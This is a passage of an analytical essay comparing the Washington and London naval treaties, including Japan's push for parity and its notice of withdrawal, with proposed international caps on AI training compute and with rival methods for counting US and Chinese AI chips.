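Japan makes the same relative gain in every row, from three-fifths of the American fleet to equality, so its offer to scrap half its ships was less generous than it sounded.

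In January 1936, Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, gave his government's full reasons for refusing Japan's plan in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that the plan kept the ratio system and set the ratio at parity. He said countries needed equal security, which he defined as superiority in each country's own waters. That depended on distance, bases, coastlines and overseas possessions as well as ships, so countries in different positions needed unequal navies. He also rejected the Japanese distinction between offensive and defensive ships, because a navy could use any ship for either purpose.

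His argument from geography is weaker than it looks. American planners assumed that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its strength for every 1,000 miles it sailed. By that rule, a Japanese fleet of ten units would reach Hawaii, about 3,400 miles from Japan, with a strength of 6.6, while an American fleet of ten would reach Manila from Hawaii with 5.2. With equal fleets, each country would have had the advantage near home, which is what Davis said he wanted.

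The result changes if the United States must also keep a third of its fleet in the Atlantic. With equal fleets, it would then have 6.7 units at Hawaii against Japan's 6.6. At the existing ratio of 10:6, Japan would arrive with only 4.0. The American case therefore depended on having two oceans to guard and on the promise to defend the Philippines, which Congress had voted in March 1934 to make independent after about ten years. Britain had a stronger case, since it had to defend Asian possessions against Japan while facing possible enemies in Europe.

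Japan's argument for parity also had difficulties. Jones asked Ōsumi why Japan needed parity if Admiral Suetsugu was right that no invader could effectively blockade it, and Ōsumi declined to comment on a newspaper story. Grew noticed that the Japanese press insisted Japan could not defend itself with less than parity while boasting that its navy could already beat the American one.

### How close the two sides came

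Japan may have cared more about the principle of parity than about the ships. In September 1934 its foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, told Neville, the American chargé, that Japan had no intention of building a navy as large as Britain's or America's (*The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*). In London, Matsudaira told Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, that Japan would never build up to a common limit, but that agreement on the principle would make "a tremendous difference", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister’s Office* (1934).

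This left room for a compromise in which Japan would have the right to an equal fleet but keep a smaller one. Britain was considering an arrangement in which each power would commit by contract to a building programme for the coming years. Matsudaira doubted that his government could accept a binding programme. Without one, Britain and the United States would have had to rely on Japan's promise not to use a right it was working hard to obtain.

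The British and Americans also disagreed about tactics. Davis reported that Washington wanted the Japanese to go home "with nothing in their pockets", because the militarists would treat any concession as a victory. Robert Craigie, a British official, thought a common front would weaken the moderates in Tokyo, who were arguing that extreme demands would drive Britain and America together.

Craigie's argument would have been stronger a few years earlier. By November 1934 most of the Japanese navy's moderates had gone, and in December the navy retired Hori, a close friend of Yamamoto's, while Yamamoto was still negotiating in London. It is hard to see who in the navy could still have used a small concession to defend a new treaty.

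### Article XXIII and the notice

Under Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, no power could withdraw before 31 December 1936. If no power had given notice two years before that date, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year of its end.

Japan wanted the other powers to give notice with it so that it would not take the blame alone. Simon refused and pointed out that Japan did not have to give notice before the end of 1934, which was only the earliest useful date. Matsudaira had also approached the French, who were unenthusiastic. Saito wrote in the note he delivered with the formal notice (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*) that no other power had accepted the proposal and that Japan was "constrained to act singly".

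The United States received Japan's notice on 29 December 1934, and Secretary of State Hull announced it the same day in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934). Some press reports gave the date as 31 December. Hull stressed that the limits would remain in force for another two years. Japan therefore did not break the treaty by giving notice, nor did it end the treaty by leaving the London conference in January 1936. The London treaty of 1930 also expired on 31 December 1936, under its own terms.

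The clause gave the powers time to negotiate, but it also prevented Britain and the United States from keeping the old treaty in force between themselves. A compute agreement would have to settle whether one party's exit releases the others. The clause also ended the freeze on Pacific bases, although Matsudaira had told Simon that Japan would probably like to keep the freeze.

Senior Japanese naval officers "joyfully" radioed news of the decision to squadrons and bases, according to the Waikato Times' *WASHINGTON TREATY* (1934).

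### A new ratio for Germany

Britain agreed to another naval ratio in June 1935, six months after Japan's notice. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement allowed Germany a fleet of 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. Germany could have 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to 100 per cent if it decided that circumstances required it. Britain had not consulted France, which used the agreement to defend its own breach of the battleship limits.

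Thirty-five per cent of the British battleship ceiling of 525,000 tons was 183,750 tons, slightly more than France or Italy had accepted in 1922. The agreement set Germany's limit as a share of Britain's fleet rather than as a fixed tonnage, so if Britain built 100,000 tons of ships to send against Japan, Germany could build another 35,000 tons in Europe.

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 set Germany's limit far above the small fleet it had under the Versailles Treaty, rather than basing it on existing ships. Britain accepted this in the hope of fixing the German navy's eventual size. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, long before Germany had built up to the limit.

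### The 1936 treaty drops the ratios

The London conference opened on 9 December 1935, within the year that Article XXIII allowed. None of the other delegations would accept Japan's proposal for a common upper limit. The State Department's *List of Papers* summarises reports that Hirota had talked the Japanese navy out of an immediate withdrawal, though Grew thought the two sides in Tokyo disagreed only about methods. The Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936. In a statement quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, it said that Japan could not accept the others' plans for limiting total tonnage.

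Italy also refused to sign, partly because the other powers were imposing sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty on 25 March 1936. Norman H. Davis, the chief delegate, told the Senate that only Britain and the United States had been willing to continue the old limits and ratios (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

The new treaty limited the size of each ship and the calibre of its guns but allowed each country to build as many ships as it liked. Battleships could still displace up to 35,000 tons, with guns no larger than 14 inches, but the gun limit would go back to 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not agree to it. The treaty also limited carriers to 23,000 tons and suspended the building of cruisers with 8-inch guns. Each country had to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship at least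 four months before starting it.

This exchange of information partly replaced the ratios. The previous autumn Bingham, the American ambassador in London, had reported that the British thought frank exchanges about building were probably the only practical way to maintain parity between the two navies without agreed totals. Davis and Anthony Eden, the new British foreign secretary, confirmed that parity in an exchange of notes. But a government could only learn from advance notice how far behind it was falling, and Japan had not promised to give any.

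Japan refused the 14-inch limit on guns in 1937 and later refused to disclose what it was building. In June 1938, only eighteen months after the ratios ended, Britain, France and the United States had to loosen the new treaty's main rule, raising the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons, with 16-inch guns.

### Who gained when the limits ended

Japan used its freedom from the treaties to build battleships they would have prohibited. Its naval staff had asked for a design with 18-inch guns in October 1934, the month Yamamoto reached London. The ship built from that request, *Yamato*, displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. If Japan could not have as many ships as the United States, it could try to have better ones. It expected the Americans to have trouble matching the ship because they wanted their battleships to fit through the Panama Canal.

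This casts some doubt on the offer to abolish offensive ships, though navies often design ships they hope never to need. It also helps explain why Matsudaira told Simon that Japan would find it hard to accept limits on individual ships without a new limit on totals.

The tonnages below are approximate and use the figures for which each navy designed its ships.

| New battleships | United States | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
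|---|---|---|---|
| Begun, 1937–1941 | 10 (390,000 tons) | 4 (256,000 tons) | 66% |
| Completed as battleships by the end of 1944 | 10 (390,000 tons) | 2 (128,000 tons) | 33% |

Japan began building nearly two-thirds as much battleship tonnage as the United States, a larger share than the old ratio allowed, but could finish only half of it. It converted the third of its four ships into a carrier and scrapped the fourth.

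Japan did gain for several years, though. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, point out that Roosevelt at first held back, hoping to draw Japan into new talks. From the start of 1937 to the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Japan and the United States each completed four fleet carriers, although the treaty's carrier ratio had been five to three. Some of these ships were started before the limits expired.

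American shipbuilding then outpaced Japan's. Congress authorised a 20 per cent increase in the fleet in 1938, and in July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, it approved another 1,325,000 tons of warships. That addition alone exceeded the 1,186,200 tons that the treaties of 1922 and 1930 had allowed the United States across all limited classes. The United States completed seventeen *Essex*-class carriers before the war ended.

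Japan's naval staff estimated that the fleet would have about 70 per cent of American strength at the end of 1941, 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The navy finally had the ratio it had wanted since 1907, but only for a few months, and this became an argument for attacking before the ratio fell. Costlow quotes a warning in a Japanese government paper of September 1941 that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

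Katō Tomosaburō had warned in 1921 that a naval arms race would leave Japan with less than 60 per cent of American strength. He was proved right twenty years later, during the Second World War. Germany was part of the reason, since Congress passed the 1940 law largely out of fear of events in Europe. By then, a treaty that still bound the United States would have greatly benefited Japan.

### Why Japan left

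Resentment of the ratio had the longest history. In July 1930, before the invasion of Manchuria and Roosevelt's shipbuilding, the Emperor received formal advice against continuing the limits. Japan also asked for parity while promising not to use it, which is hard to explain without some concern for status. But the navy had operated under a 60 per cent ratio in battleships since 1922, so resentment alone does not explain why the government gave way to it in 1934.

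Domestic politics explains the timing better. By 1934 Ōsumi had removed most of the Navy Ministry officers who had helped Hamaguchi overrule the naval staff in 1930, and party leaders no longer ran the government. Grew reported rumours of two recent plots against it.

The best-known violence came too late to have caused the withdrawal. On 26 February 1936, army rebels killed former prime minister Saitō Makoto and finance minister Takahashi Korekiyo. Takahashi had praised the Washington conference in 1922 for saving money. Costlow says the political assassinations extended to Japan's prime minister in 1936, but the prime minister at the time, Okada Keisuke, escaped.

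Japan's expansion in China changed what the ratio meant to both the United States and Japan. Grew wanted the United States to maintain the ratio because he thought Japan would ignore American protests about China unless a fleet backed them. Japanese expansionists had the same reason to want it gone. Simon told Matsudaira that Japan was proposing to end the whole system on which peace in the Pacific rested. But Japan offered to keep the Four-Power Treaty, and its army had conquered Manchuria while the naval limits were in force, so expansion did not require Japan to abandon the limits, though it made them less tolerable.

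Rearmament by countries outside the treaty explains very little about Japan's notice to withdraw, because Germany's naval agreement with Britain came six months later. It helps more to explain why negotiators failed to find a replacement. Britain could not set its own total without knowing how many ships Germany and Italy would have, and Davis cited instability in Europe and Africa as well as the Far East when he refused to change the ratios.

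Maurer and Maurer argue that American weakness encouraged Japan's naval leaders to believe they could compete, while Japanese spokesmen complained that the Americans were building too much. Both explanations for Japan's withdrawal can be partly true, since Japan had planned for a weak American navy and then saw it begin to grow.

Grew believed that Japan would seek a compromise once the United States had completed its treaty fleet, but Maurer and Maurer acknowledge that even the huge American programme of the late 1930s failed to bring Japan back to negotiations. The American programme might have worked better if it had begun earlier, while the Treaty faction still had influence, but nobody can test that. The change inside the Japanese navy and government seems to have mattered most, because it removed the people who preferred an inferior ratio to an arms race.

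### Were fourteen years of restraint a success?

The treaty worked as intended for battleships. In November 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan had twenty-six new capital ships under construction or on order. Between the treaty's signing and its expiry they began only two, both British and both allowed by its terms. Britain started its next pair on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits ended, which suggests the treaty had been holding it back.

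Critics reply that restraint left the democracies weak when they most needed to be strong. Costlow quotes John Maurer's judgement that Britain and America made "a serious strategic blunder" by trying to preserve the system in the 1930s instead of rearming. Years without orders had also shrunk the industries that made guns and armour, and in 1938 Britain had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

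This criticism fits Britain better than the United States. Until 1934 Congress funded fewer cruisers, destroyers and carriers than the treaties allowed, so the limits cannot have held it back. Hopes of further treaties may have discouraged spending, but so did the depression and the public's dislike of armaments. In 1939, after the treaty freeze on bases had ended, the House of Representatives still refused money to improve the harbour at Guam, which is slight evidence that the freeze had not been the only obstacle.

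The claim of fourteen years of restraint is also too broad, because total tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines was not limited until 1930. The limits lasted almost fifteen years for battleships and less than seven for most other warships. This was still a considerable achievement, and in the 1920s it saved all three governments from a naval race that none of them wanted to pay for, though by 1934 Japan's leaders were willing to pay for one.

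## Proposals to cap AI compute, 2023–2026

Most of the AI treaties researchers have proposed since 2023 would regulate models by how much computation went into training them, with the same thresholds in every country. They resemble the Washington ratios of 1922 less than the London treaty of 1936, which limited individual warships but not how many a country could build.

### A moratorium with two thresholds

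In 2023, Miotti published a draft treaty to cap AI compute, one of the few written out in full at the time. It set two thresholds. Governments would ban any AI system, civilian or military, that took more than 10^24 operations to train. Between 10^21 and 10^24, developers would have to show that they followed safety rules, such as outside audits and information security.

Under the draft, each government would report how many advanced chips it had in large concentrations and where they were. The draft has no provision for taking chips from their owners or limiting how many a country holds.

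The draft is stricter about models that already exist. It bans building, possessing, or using a system above the upper threshold. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. A country that joined then would have had to stop using all the models it owned above that level, much as the naval powers had to scrap finished battleships.

Miotti expected both thresholds to fall as better methods reduced the computation developers needed, and governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. If methods improve threefold a year, the upper threshold would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 within three years to stay equally strict. A government would therefore be agreeing to a limit without knowing its later values, whereas the naval powers knew their tonnage limits to the end of 1936.

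The proposed treaty would enter into force once two countries ratified it, whereas the Washington treaty required ratification by all five powers. This would make it easy to start, but if those two countries had few chips, the compute cap would restrain hardly anyone.

### A threshold that triggers audits

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty. Developers would need audits of their models, information security and management above an agreed compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine models above the threshold and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Otherwise, development could go ahead.

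Earlier proposals include those of Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and his co-authors, and the campaign group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, provide a comparison.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | Safety regulation, then a ban above 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may build models, with a ban above 2.5 × 10^25 |
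| Trager and co-authors | 10^24 | Governments enforce international standards |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Developers must pass safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers have extra duties |
| Biden's order | 10^26 | Developers had to report to the US government |

The treaty proposals differ by a factor of 10,000 in the amount of compute at which regulation would begin. The naval powers argued for a month over whether Japan should have 60 or 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but they broadly agreed on how large a battleship was. There is no similar agreement on how much compute makes a model dangerous. Each threshold in the table is the same for every country.

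The conditional treaty would be easier for companies to accept than a ban, but it depends on tests that do not yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. China had no official institute when they wrote, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

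The naval treaties had the same weakness, because each navy reported its own tonnage, and Italy and Japan understated theirs. A foreign observer could at least estimate a cruiser's weight from its dimensions. A finding that a model is safe involves more judgement and would be harder to check from outside.

### A ban with monitored chips

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, is much more detailed. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. There could be exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

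Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train one further with more than 10^23 operations. The Washington treaty similarly let navies keep old battleships but add no more than 3,000 tons of protection to each.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, but they would still own them.

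Countries could hold any number of chips, so the common limit on each run would leave them with very different capacities. The table uses the draft's estimates of how long a run of 10^24 operations takes, which assume the chips work at half their top speed. The last column divides a year by that time.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time for one run at the limit | Possible runs in a year |
|---|---|---|
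| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 31 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | about 310 |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | about 3,100 |

The inspectors could refuse to approve so many runs. The difference may also matter less than it would for ships, because ten small training runs do not add up to one large model the way ten battleships add up to a fleet. This is probably the best argument for a common limit without quotas. A country with more chips could still test more ideas for improving its models, so the draft restricts research into better training methods.

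Another provision of the draft would allow a limit on the number of AI chips produced each year, which could make national shares an issue. The limit would be intended to let countries replace old chips and grow modestly without letting any of them stockpile enough to break out of the agreement quickly. The draft does not say who would receive the chips. Sales between members would normally go ahead, so the chips would presumably go to the highest bidders. A country that expected to be outbid would have good reason to demand a guaranteed share, and the negotiators would then need something like a ratio.

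The draft does divide authority, giving the United States and China an equal say even if one had many more chips. They would be the only initial members of an executive council that would run the agreement by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other members of the agreement could make suggestions but would have no vote unless they joined the council.

### What these authors take from the Washington treaty

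In their commentary on the training limit, Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty as a precedent for countries setting a ceiling below what they already had. They write that its displacement limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and that it lists those ships by name. In their commentary on registering chips, they cite the powers' exchange of ship inventories and promise to report replacements.

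The comparison with the inventories is sound, but the comparison with scrapping confuses two parts of the treaty. The powers scrapped finished ships because they had agreed how large a fleet each would keep, not because of the limit on the size of each new battleship, which is the closest parallel to a limit on each training run. The AI draft cites the scrapping as a precedent but leaves out the division between countries that caused it.

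Scher and colleagues say that earlier treaties show such measures are feasible, but they do not claim that the measures will be effective in a new field.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such an agreement should end and compares the Washington treaty with other treaties on weapons and the environment. Finke considers the treaty relevant because it put numerical limits on technology that did not yet exist, such as the displacement of future ships and the calibre of their guns. This is partly right, since the treaty ruled out the very large battlecruisers Britain had planned, but it mainly limited a type of ship navies had used for decades.

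Finke also describes the treaty's termination clause but mistakenly dates Japan's notice to the end of a "24-year period". Japan gave notice less than thirteen years after signing. Finke later cites the treaty's "relative success" as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up. The treaty is weak evidence for omitting one, because it had a termination clause and Japan used it.

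Neither Finke nor Scher and colleagues discuss the 5:5:3 ratio or propose fixed national shares of compute. The Continuations blog post comes closer but gives no figures. The naval ratios have therefore had little influence on these proposals, even those that cite the treaty.

### Limits that one country sets for others

The United States has set national limits on chips without negotiating them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule let eighteen close allies import advanced chips without a national ceiling and largely barred imports by China and other countries subject to American arms embargoes.

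Most other countries had a basic allowance equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, to last until the end of 2027. The allowance was set at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, and an H100 counts as 15,824 units. A government could double the allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security.

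The rule also required American cloud companies with the broadest type of licence to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 7 per cent of it in any one country outside the group of close allies.

These allowances looked like compute quotas, but the recipient countries had not agreed to them, and the United States accepted no limit on its own chips. In 1921, by contrast, Hughes began by offering to give up more tonnage than he asked of either Britain or Japan. An export limit is far quicker to introduce than a treaty because no rival has to consent or admit inspectors, but it is also easy to drop. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.

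The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China was a limit of the same kind, and China promised nothing in return for the chips it could buy.

### Talks between the United States and China

A common limit on training would disadvantage the leading country more than its rivals. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead under their proposed agreement. The United States refused a similar bargain in the 1930s, when Japan proposed an equal ceiling for every navy. It might more readily accept a ratio that preserved some of its advantage, but China would then have to agree to stay behind, as Japan did in 1921.

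Neither government has agreed to either kind of limit on compute. In September 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Scher and colleagues describe how talks like these could lead to a treaty. The two countries would start with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. They would then exchange confidential reports on their data centres and most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after these steps. The September announcement belongs near the start of this sequence, because an incident channel does not require either country to disclose how many chips it has.

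Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they would welcome a slower pace of AI development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Senator Lodge had been just as doubtful about Hughes's plan before the Washington conference.

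## Counting AI chips by the rules of 1922

Estimates from 2026 put US AI compute at about six to fourteen times China's. Most of that range comes from different rules for assigning chips to countries. Hughes could read out a list of warships by name, but nobody has such a list for chips. Negotiators who wanted to copy his method would first have to agree on what to count.

In April 2026, AI Frontiers put the American advantage over China at roughly 10:1, probably between 9:1 and 12:1. The naval ratio between the United States and Japan was 5:3, or 1.67:1. If the United States were set at 5, as in the treaty, a 10:1 ratio would give China 0.5, less than a third of what France and Italy each received.

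### What the estimates measure

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, has counted chips by location and by owner. Its *Geopolitics of AI* counts them by location, using customs records and domestic production figures. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts compute by owner, dividing chip makers' sales among buyers using company accounts and studies of large data centres. By this count, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25 per cent. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, which leaves out other American owners.

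The count by owner also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these in two ways and combines the results. One method adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the volume each handles. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the range comes from a guess that investigators detect somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling.

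ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts everything Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent in other countries.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
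| **Total** | **about 2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

A second ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models need for training and use, and also got about 2.8 million. The match is reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within a factor of ten.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table below combines these figures, though the count by location runs to mid-2026 and the others to roughly the end of 2025.

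| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 72% | about 10% | 7:1 |
| Ownership, without smuggled chips | at least 71% | just over 5% | about 14:1 |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | at least 71% | about 8.4% | about 8.5:1 |
| Use | at most 86% | 14% | at most 6:1 |

The last row counts all the compute that China does not use as American, which overstates the US share. Even with that assumption, ChinaTalk's range for China would give a ratio between 10:1 and 3:1.

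Only about 18 per cent of the compute is located outside the United States and China, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputers as marginal. In 1922 Britain had the same ceiling as the United States, so the balance in negotiations over compute would be very different.

Outsiders can check some of these figures by examining data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts one in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment and company statements. This method works for large sites whose locations are known. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

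The uncertainty would matter even without a treaty. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on competition with China, wants the United States to approve chip exports only while it has at least ten times China's compute. The United States is well above that ratio by the ownership count without smuggled chips, but may already be below it by the other three counts.

### Chips or H100-equivalents

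A simple count of chips would favour China. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports, using Epoch AI's data, that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. Its average chip therefore had at most slightly more than half the power of the average chip worldwide.

The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits, shows how much the count depends on the unit. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. H100-equivalents usually compare chips by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, and by that measure 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than an H100, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for running finished models. Measured by bandwidth,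 China's H20s would count as more than 1.5 million H100-equivalents, although the American total would change too.

Epoch AI says its conversions are approximate and work best for training, where processing speed is usually the bottleneck. An agreement to limit training could therefore reasonably use them, but one to limit how many AI systems a country can run would need to give more weight to memory. The governments would probably argue for whichever unit suited them, as the British and American navies did over the cruiser yardstick.

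Even an official figure can be ambiguous. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit. The Chinese total therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 800,000 if they used 8-bit.

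### Location, ownership and use

A warship belonged to one navy wherever it sailed, but the same AI chips can have ties to several countries. For example, an American company may own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese company. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

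Counting chips by location is the easiest method to check, because an inspector can visit the building. But it would count computers that mostly serve foreigners against Malaysia's limit, and it would let a country avoid its own limit by renting chips abroad. Counting by ownership would not count foreign-owned chips against the host country, but it would still leave rented chips out of the renter's total. It is also a poor measure of who develops AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

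Counting chips by use comes closest to measuring what a country can do, but customers can change from one day to the next. A fair count would have to average their use over several months and rely on cloud companies' records.

The United States has already adopted a rule of this kind for exports. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new controls on data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from China and other restricted countries. The controls cover a customer if it, or the company that ultimately owns it, has its headquarters in one of those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are for a data centre that will give such a customer access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard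 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of fifty unconnected sites would have 35,000 chips but apparently stay below the threshold. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. If a treaty had the same exemption, a company could describe its chips as recommender hardware until it needed them for something else.

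Rented compute is too large to ignore, at 36 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented compute could reach a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

Each government would want as many chips as possible to count as its own when the shares were set, but as few as possible when the limits were enforced. The United States would therefore prefer to leave China's rented chips out of the opening count and include them afterwards, while China would prefer the opposite. The naval powers used different measures for old and new ships, but that changed tonnages by a few per cent. Including rented chips raises ChinaTalk's estimate for China by more than half, so a compute agreement would need to use the same rule throughout.

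Smuggled chips would be an even harder case. China could claim a larger share by declaring them, but that would show American investigators where to look. The United States would have to reward China for chips obtained in breach of American law. If both governments chose not to count them, China would start with several hundred thousand chips outside the cap.

### Chips on order

The closest equivalent of a half-built battleship is an order for chips that the maker has not delivered.

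Suppose country A has 100 units of compute installed and 60 on order, while country B has 10 installed and 20 on order. They agree to cap their combined holdings at the 110 units already installed and to divide that total in proportion to each country's opening count.

| Credit for orders | Count, A to B | Ratio | A's quota | B's quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 10 | 10:1 | 100 | 10 |
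| Half | 130 to 20 | 6.5:1 | 95.3 | 14.7 |
| Full | 160 to 30 | 5.3:1 | 92.6 | 17.4 |

A would argue for counting only installed chips, because a buyer can cancel an order and chips that don't exist yet provide no computing power. B would argue for counting ordered chips in full, because it has committed the money and a count of installed chips would freeze it at its current size just before it grew. Counting ordered chips at half is an obvious compromise, but it is no more principled than the alternatives.

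Full credit takes 7.4 units from A, about 7 per cent of its quota, and raises B's quota by 74 per cent. B therefore has far more at stake, and A would lose fairly little by conceding the point in return for something else. But A would have to switch off chips it was already using, and it might care more about keeping a ratio of 10:1 than about the 7.4 units.

Credit for orders helps the country with more on order relative to what it already has. B's orders equal 200 per cent of its existing stock, and A's equal 60 per cent. In 1921 the United States was in B's position and argued for counting new ships. At full tonnage, its new ships came to 85 per cent of its completed fleet, compared with 63 per cent for Japan.

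It is not clear whether counting chips on order would help or hurt China. AI Frontiers reports Chinese orders for more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200s, each about as fast as an H100. According to ChinaTalk, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its own territory, so counting those orders in full would more than double its total. But American companies have very large orders too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and according to Banyan Hill, the United States received 78 per cent of all new compute in the first half of the year. If American orders are larger relative to the existing American stock than Chinese orders are to China's, counting orders would hurt China.

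The United States also controls whether China receives the H200s. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), American officials review certain chip exports to China case by case. Washington could reduce China's orders before a count by refusing licences, whereas Hughes had no such power over Japanese shipyards. ChinaTalk left the H200 orders out of its estimate because nobody had confirmed them.

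A treaty could limit inflated orders by crediting only money the buyer could not recover, much as the Americans valued the *West Virginia* by what they had spent on her. It would also have to define "installed", since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips may not come into use right away.

### Factories as shipyards

Chip factories are the modern equivalent of shipyards, and counting them would widen the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

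The fall comes even though Epoch AI also expects Huawei to catch up in memory. Nvidia's advantage in usable high-speed memory would shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia 99 times Huawei's computing power, so Huawei would have about 1 per cent as much as Nvidia.

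Nobody outside China knows Huawei's output well. AI Frontiers reports that the Trump administration expected the company to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Each chip is equivalent to roughly three-quarters of an H100, so the two figures differ by about 450,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for the chips on Chinese territory.

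A count of factories would also need a rule for deciding which country to credit with the chips. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A count by location would credit most of Nvidia's production to Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. The American export rule of November 2026 instead uses a test based on where the company that designed a chip is based and who ultimately owns that company. By that test, Nvidia's chips are American, whoever makes them.

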